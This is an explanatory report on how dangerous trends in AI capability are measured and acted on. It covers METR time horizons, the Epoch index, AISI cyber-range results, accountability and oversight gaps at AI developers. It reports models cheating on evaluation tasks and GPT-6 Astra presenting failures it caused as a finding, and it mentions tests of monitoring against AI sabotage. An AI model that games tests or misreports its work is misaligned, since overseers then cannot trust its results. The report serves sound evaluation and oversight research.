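# Accountability and human judgement in catching dangerous trends in AI development

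## What it takes to catch a dangerous trend in time

A trend in artificial intelligence (AI) development is a change over time in what AI systems can do, how they behave or how fast they improve. It is dangerous if it would lead to serious harm should people fail to notice it or act on it. Catching such a trend requires tools to measure it and people who can interpret the results and get an organisation to respond. AI capabilities now grow so fast that a correct warning can come too late to be useful.

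An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data rather than from rules people wrote out one by one. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers inside the model until its output scores well by a standard the developer chose. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to run programs or browse the web, and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A good benchmark result shows that a model can do something, but not whether it will pursue the aims its developer intended. Misalignment is when a model pursues other aims, for example by hiding its mistakes or cheating on the scoring of a task.

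AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building better AI systems, could speed up all the other trends. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. According to the *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, agents have done significant engineering work at AI companies, and where results are easy to check they finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. If better models help to build still better ones, each improvement could speed up the next. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. The organisers concluded that new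 data might not settle the matter, because the rival views start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Five steps from a trend to a remedy

Remedying a dangerous trend takes five steps. Someone has to measure what is changing, notice that the measurement has moved, interpret the movement, decide what to do and act. In a small team, one person might do all five in an afternoon. At a large company, different people tend to do them, and each step has a counterpart outside the company, where external evaluators (organisations that test a developer's models or examine its evidence) do part of the work.

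| Step | At a frontier developer | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Teams that test models during training and before release | External evaluators and academic researchers |
| Notice | Those teams, and staff who work with the models every day | Evaluators, forecasters, journalists, users |
| Interpret | Safety researchers and the authors of the company's reports on risk | Evaluators with access to company evidence; analysts without it |
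| Decide | Executives, sometimes the board | Ministers, legislators, regulators |
| Act | Engineers who restrict, retrain or withdraw a model | Agencies that enforce rules; organisations that protect their own systems |

Developers have a head start over outsiders. Companies often use new models in their own research before the public sees them, as CSET notes, and outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to disclose. Measuring a model takes time even after an outsider gets access. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the thousand or so test runs behind one figure should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people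 check suspicious runs by hand for cheating. Some models never get a figure. METR added its last model to that page in May 2026 and listed three recent releases, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, as unmeasured. By October, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of AI coding agents, described the series as no longer actively updated. On 20 November, METR presented new evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The second half of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

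Noticing a trend takes many measurements, because no single test result can show one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a new internal estimate in February 2026 gave 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trend lines. AISI noticed the change but said it was unclear whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

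Evaluators can have access to a company's internal evidence and still find it hard to interpret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluator examine internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it.

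Interpreting is also a separate job from deciding, as the same episode shows. Anthropic had promised to treat AI-driven acceleration as a warning threshold, a level stated in advance at which a developer has committed to act. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that week that it "may imminently meet" it. Whether or not Cotra was right, her conclusion triggered no action, because Anthropic had made the promise and the decision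 was its to make.

Deciding and acting depend on institutions, which may not speed up as AI does. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding a new technology and developing a response to it already takes years. They also warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty measures, such as restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Skipping checks to shorten the first three steps would make such measures more likely.

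### Intuition and structured judgement

People notice a trend, interpret it and decide what to do about it. They can use intuition, an unaided sense that things are or are not fine, or structured judgement, an estimate with stated reasons that somebody else can check. An engineer's bad feeling about a model is quick and may be well founded, but a colleague who doesn't share it has no reasoning to examine.

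*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a seven-week-old forecast that is a good example of the structured kind, partly because it went wrong. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her central guess to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the long-run rate, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. The increase from five hours to 12 was more than half of the doublings she had allowed for the entire year, and the two models came out two and a half months apart. She judged the forecast much too conservative.

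Because Cotra had written down her reasons, anyone could see that the doubling rate was wrong and correct it with ten months of the year left. The new figure would not have contradicted a mere sense in January that progress was fast. A structured estimate can still be imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval around the 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra had to judge for herself how much weight to give the figure.

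### Accountability

A sound judgement may have no effect if the people who receive it are free to ignore it. What would stop them is usually called accountability, though the word often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

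Bovens uses several of these terms broadly. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences include bad publicity as well as fines and dismissal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office that exposes waste, for example, usually relies on parliament to press the minister. But Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if they never follow, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone therefore does not count as accountability, because it provides information without guaranteeing that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

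When a company tests its newest model, concludes that the model is safe enough to release and posts a report on its website, it is an actor explaining its conduct. The forum is harder to identify, because the report is addressed to nobody in particular. Readers may send questions, but the company may leave them unanswered. They may also judge the report poor, which may cause the company some embarrassment, or none if the flaw lies in evidence it did not publish. By the definition, this is transparency with a weak element of accountability, however honest the company is. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of the actor, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement in which a forum can hold the actor to account. The company may well have the virtue, but little of the mechanism is in place.

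METR's work at Anthropic involved more accountability. METR examined non-public evidence, reached its own conclusions and published them. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It could impose no consequences beyond publicity. That puts it in roughly the position of an audit office, which relies on parliament to act on its findings, and raises the question of who would act on METR's.

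Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, since actors answer for what they have already done. With a fast trend, that may be after the harm. He adds that accountability also helps prevent harm. A manager who expects to explain in public any decision to set a warning aside has a reason to take warnings seriously when they arrive.

### The oversight gap

A company can willingly answer to outsiders and still know little about its own research, particularly once AI agents do much of the work. Chan and colleagues say that an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish the oversight it gets from oversight capacity, the ability to oversee,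 which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. An actor may leave capacity unused because oversight costs money and slows work down, or because it is negligent.

Suppose that agents at a company produce 1,000 code changes a week that need human review. The staff have the time and skill to review 800 but review only 500. Hiring more reviewers would address 200 of the 500 unreviewed changes, but the other 300 go unread even though the existing staff could have read them. A regulator who asked only about capacity would see a company that falls short by a fifth, when half of the changes go through unexamined.

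Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, can be monitored continuously in ways human employees would not accept, and free researchers to check results by taking over routine work. But researchers may equally use that time to make models more capable. Agents also produce more work to review, and people who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will be stronger, and they propose fourteen metrics to find out.

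### The arithmetic of delay

Each of the five steps takes time, and the quantity in question goes on growing meanwhile. If it doubles every *T* days, then a delay of *d* days multiplies it by

2^(*d*/*T*).

The estimated doubling time, *T*, of the time horizon depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's data since 2023 separately and gives 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. A doubling time of 105 days is within this interval and makes the arithmetic easy. At that rate, the quantity grows by about a third during a six-week delay (2^(42/105) ≈ 1.32) and more than triples over six months.

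| Doubling time | Two weeks' delay | Six weeks' delay | Six months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | × 1.12 | × 1.39 | × 4.2 |
| 105 days | × 1.10 | × 1.32 | × 3.3 |
| 131 days | × 1.08 | × 1.25 | × 2.6 |
| 196 days | × 1.05 | × 1.16 | × 1.9 |

When a company reports every six months, a change can wait anywhere from almost no time to six months to be reported. The average wait is three months, which means growth by a factor of 1.8, and writing the report adds further delay. When the steps follow one another their delays add up, so saving a week in a committee reduces the total delay as much as saving a week in the laboratory. The formula can also be used to find the longest acceptable delay. For a reading to be no more than 10% out of date at a doubling time of 105 days, all five steps together can take about two weeks, and METR's testing alone can take that long.

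These figures assume a steady rate. If growth is speeding up, a planner who relies on the last estimate will expect too little growth. The length of hacking tasks would grow 1.7 times in half a year at the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, but 2.4 times at the 4.7-month doubling time it estimated in February.

All of this applies to a measured quantity, not to danger itself. Tripling a model's time horizon does not make it three times as dangerous. It may add no danger, or it may enable the model to do a particular harmful thing for the first time. How much harm follows depends on safeguards and on who has access. Task difficulty does not rise steadily with the horizon either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ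 little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The rate of growth in time horizons is also more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. (Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR enlarged its set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.) In the same analysis, a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of growth at a doubling time of 105 days. Two careful teams could thus agree on how fast models are improving and still disagree by months about when a model crossed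 a given threshold.

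## How the growth of AI capabilities is measured

Most public evidence on the growth of AI capabilities comes from two measures. METR's time horizon expresses test results as hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Both are meant to address the problem that the best models eventually answer almost everything on a benchmark correctly, after which its scores cannot show further progress.

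### The time horizon, step by step

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work takes in an ordinary job, because the contractors start each task without knowing its context. A new hire could finish a two-hour task in two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

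METR then gives the same tasks to a model. It connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and see the results, and adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on every task in a larger set, with a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the method is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The logarithm makes every doubling count equally, so going from 5 minutes to 10 is as large a step as going from 5 hours to 10. The curve can be written as

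*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *p* is the model's probability of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in the inner brackets is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the value of *k*.

Two points on the curve are enough to recover all of it. METR added GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to its series in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. (These figures may predate a correction that METR made to its curve fitting in March, so they serve here as an illustration.) In minutes, *h* is 394. For the probability to be 0.8 at 55 minutes, (55/394)^*k* must equal 0.25, which gives

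*k* = ln 4 / ln(394/55) = 1.386 / 1.969 ≈ 0.70.

For a task that takes a person eight hours (480 minutes), (480/394)^0.70 ≈ 1.15, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1.15), or 47%. The same formula gives the predicted success rate for tasks of other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 17 minutes | 90% |
| 55 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours 34 minutes | 50% |
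| 8 hours | 47% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The model that completes half of all tasks of six and a half hours would still complete more than a fifth of those that take a working week, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

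A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so it is not the length of time an agent can work alone.

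The estimates are also imprecise. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets the interval by repeating the calculation on random redraws of its tasks. A redraw with more of the hard tasks can produce a very different horizon for the same model.

### How fast the horizon grows

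METR introduced the method in March 2025, applied it to models going back to 2019, and estimated a doubling time of about seven months. It also found that an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date.

The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that follows METR's data, has the newest estimate. As of October 2026, it puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), barely different from METR's own estimate in January. At that rate, the horizon grows about 7-fold in a year (5 to 11 across the interval), compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

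The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. If growth has sped up, a line fitted from 2019 understates the current pace because it includes the slower early years. A line fitted from 2024 better reflects recent growth but rests on fewer models, so one or two unusual releases can change its slope. METR also revises its estimates for individual models. For its January update, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, because some were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but after the March correction its data listed about 12 hours, according to Metavert.

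METR's series stops in May, so a doubling time based on it and published in October leaves out every model released over the summer and autumn.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a broader range of capabilities than the length of software tasks does. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks, few of which cover both old and new models. Old benchmarks are too easy to separate the newest models, and people rarely run new benchmarks on retired models. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

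Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three quantities that the statistical model estimates from the scores. They are the capability of each AI model, *C*, the difficulty of each benchmark, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how quickly scores on that benchmark climb as capability rises. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so the procedure looks for the values that together best reproduce all the observed scores. A model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Although each estimate depends on the other, the scores determine the values as long as the benchmarks are linked by models tested on more than one of them.

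In an invented example, two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have an *a* of 1, and the difficulty of the easy one is set at 0. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is also 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It also scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 4, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy one. The oldest and newest models can now be compared on one scale, although they took no test in common.

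The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. Adding ten to every value would not change any prediction, so Epoch AI has to set the zero and the size of a point by convention. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. A score of 166 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scored 83. To make the scores easier to interpret, Epoch converts them back into the score a model would be expected to get on each benchmark.

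Plotting the best models' scores against their release dates gives a line whose slope is the rate of progress. If the slope doubles, models gain as much in six months as they used to gain in a year. Dividing the current slope by the slope in an earlier reference period gives the acceleration factor, which is 2 in this case. Anthropic's promised threshold, progress at twice an earlier rate, is a ratio of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting such accelerations as one of its uses and mentions the automation of AI research as a possible cause. The slope alone cannot identify the cause, because a company that bought far more computing power could produce the same increase.

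A change in the rate of progress also takes time to detect. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year, with individual releases scattered about 3 points around the trend line. If the rate doubles, new models will be only 2.5 points above the old line after three months, which is within the scatter, and 5 points above it after six. An analyst would have to wait most of a year to be sure. Epoch AI adds that its method is designed to detect a single date on which the rate changed, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual and harder to identify.

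### When models outgrow the tests

Epoch AI calls its index "saturation-proof" because new benchmarks can replace old ones, but this works only while people keep making harder benchmarks. Scores near the top of the curve contain little information. When *a* is 1, going from 98% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, so one or two wrong answer keys could hide a substantial improvement. Such faults are common enough to matter. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

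METR released an enlarged task set at the end of January 2026 and described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report (METR, 2026). In May it added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimating a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At a doubling time of 129 days, that interval spans almost a year of progress. METR warned alongside the result that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

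The reason is a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Running each of these six times gives 30 attempts, but a model that can do a task often succeeds every time, so the attempts are closer to five independent observations than to 30. If those five tasks were the only evidence, solving one more of them would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as the one for GPT-5.2, a rise from 50% to 70% at a given length more than triples the estimated horizon. The shorter tasks make the estimate somewhat more stable, but they cannot show where a model begins to fail if it passes nearly all of them.

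In June, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. Figures reported by R&D World, a trade publication, show that the model's measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the suspect runs.

| Treatment of suspected cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
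| Discard the run | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to some 19 months of growth at the current rate. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is defensible, since a model that cheats has not done the task, but it may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. The problem affects more than one model. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert.

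METR has since looked for other kinds of evidence. Its February report mentions the need for still longer tasks and for research into how benchmark success translates into real-world effects, and in November Kinniment and colleagues presented new results on public models. None of this work has yet replaced the time horizon with another measure that the public can follow from one model to the next. Long tasks are slow to make because someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

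### Sudden jumps in hacking ability

Outside testers have reported more abrupt changes in hacking ability than in any other AI capability. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

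That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

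| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is evidence of what the models can do, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Even so, AISI said it supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability defined in the company's safety rules.

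When a model goes from never succeeding to always succeeding, part of the apparent leap may come from the form of the test. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of getting through each of 32 steps. If that chance is 90%, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore appears as a sudden jump in complete attacks. The results on "The Last Ones" fit this pattern, since the average number of steps completed rose by about a third between the two Claude models while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. The jump is still real for defenders, because a network remains secure if intruders fail to get in, however close they come.

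AISI's separate series on the length of hacking tasks avoids the all-or-nothing problem, but it caps the number of tokens a model can use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI's February estimate of the doubling time applied to tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. AISI let some models use up to 100 million on "The Last Ones". A model may therefore be able to do much more than the series records if someone pays for the extra tokens.

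Epoch AI examined the earlier jump in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real advance in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It remained unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The difference matters because a model that is good at exploiting flaws is most dangerous to organisations that are slow to repair known ones, while a model that is good at finding flaws threatens everyone who uses the software.

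### Work without an answer key

All these tests use tasks with a clear measure of success, and much of the work people do has none. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results against the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

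When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models in that round, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A researcher who delegated the experiment and read only the conclusion would have misjudged what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and again none met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level at the top of the ECI, so the index did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were to one employer. The choice of tasks also biases the exercise. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the first round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably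 at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as models master them, the average will understate how much of its work they can do.

Scores also tend to describe a model at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how reliably models do easy things. Its benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, and the same five models averaged 85.8% on it.

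If the mistakes were random, the drop would have been far larger. A model that is right 97% of the time would have only a 61% chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, most of them about images. The benchmark also exaggerates how often models fail at simple things, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. The study did not test whether the same person would answer correctly every time.

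The type of danger determines whether a model's best or worst performance matters more. An attacker can often try again, and a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. For attacks, a test that records only typical performance will therefore give a warning too late. If a company relies on a model to check code or watch other models for misbehaviour, a high average score is little reassurance, because a rare lapse may let something harmful through.

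Unreleased models are missing from the public record. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, and it warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models. Some evaluators test models before release. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but everyone else had to wait until December for the result. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, its time horizon should be about 1.6 times as long at the current rate of growth. Outsiders cannot check how far ahead the internal model is unless the company shares its results or gives an evaluator access.

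## How fast AI is speeding up its own development, and what could slow it

A capability index can show that models are improving faster, but not whether the cause is more computing power, more staff or AI's own help with the research. The cause matters because progress driven by spending slows when the money or chips run out, whereas AI that helps to build better AI could keep raising the pace. Telling the causes apart requires data from inside AI companies about who or what does the research and what slows it down.

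### What companies could track

Chan and colleagues drew up their fourteen metrics in March 2026 because the existing data came mainly from benchmarks, most of them in software engineering. A model's score on coding tasks gives little idea of how much faster a research team works with the model, or how many mistakes the team misses. The table sorts the metrics by main purpose, though several serve more than one.

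| Main purpose | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, AI and mixed teams; staff views on AI use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions; researcher time allocation; researcher headcount and performance; distribution of computing power; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Pace of progress | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
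| Oversight | Tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage by an AI; tests for misalignment; retrospectives on errors that escaped review; incidents in which AI subverted real research |

Software would measure researcher time allocation by recording how people divide their days between activities such as writing code and checking AI output. A company would have to run the software and settle the privacy questions, but an outside group could build it. Total review hours can be falsely reassuring unless they are compared with the amount of work that needed checking. Suppose a team used to spend 10 hours a week reviewing 100 code changes, or six minutes on each. With AI agents, it spends 15 hours reviewing 800 changes. Review time has risen by half, but each change now gets little more than a minute.

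Capital share is spending on computing power as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. Companies already have the figures, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them in confidence and publish only industry-wide totals. But the share also changes for other reasons. A company that spends $6 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing power to train a larger model, the share rises to 86% without any automation. If competition for researchers doubles its wage bill instead, the share falls to 60%, even if AI has taken over half their work. Data on how a company uses its computing power helps to distinguish automation from these other causes, because automation should increase the portion used to run models for the company's own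 staff.

To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, a company would survey the people involved in each important choice, such as which research to prioritise, whether to start a large training run or whether to release a model. Chan and colleagues propose that outside groups help design the questions and that governments receive the answers confidentially. Somebody must first decide which decisions count as high-stakes, and a company that defines them narrowly will report little AI involvement. The answers also depend on how people see their own role. A manager who approves an AI-drafted plan after reading an AI-written summary may sincerely record the decision as a human one.

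Retrospectives would give the most direct measure of the oversight gap, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take a company the most effort. The company would tag AI-written code and analyses when they are produced, record how closely people checked them, and later count how many had defects. Simply comparing defect rates could be very misleading, because people check risky work more carefully. If 6% of closely reviewed changes later prove faulty and only 2% of lightly reviewed ones do, the reviewers may still be doing their job well, since the closely reviewed changes were riskier to begin with. Assigning some changes at random to closer review would remove this problem. The count would still leave out defects that nobody has found yet, which are probably most common in the newest work.

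Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would worry them most if defects were also rising.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR used several of these kinds of data in its November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use.

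The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The data include models that Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these on the same timeline as public models by using the day each became available to most employees. METR's central estimate is that scores are now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

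The interval understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical method. An index of this kind must assume a distribution of task difficulty. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

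Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the comparison and the higher figure deserves more trust. It matters which explanation is right, because at a rate of 1.4, a year's work would produce less than seventeen months of progress at the old pace.

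Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) He points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos, with growth otherwise continuing as before, but writes that the unreleased models rule this out.

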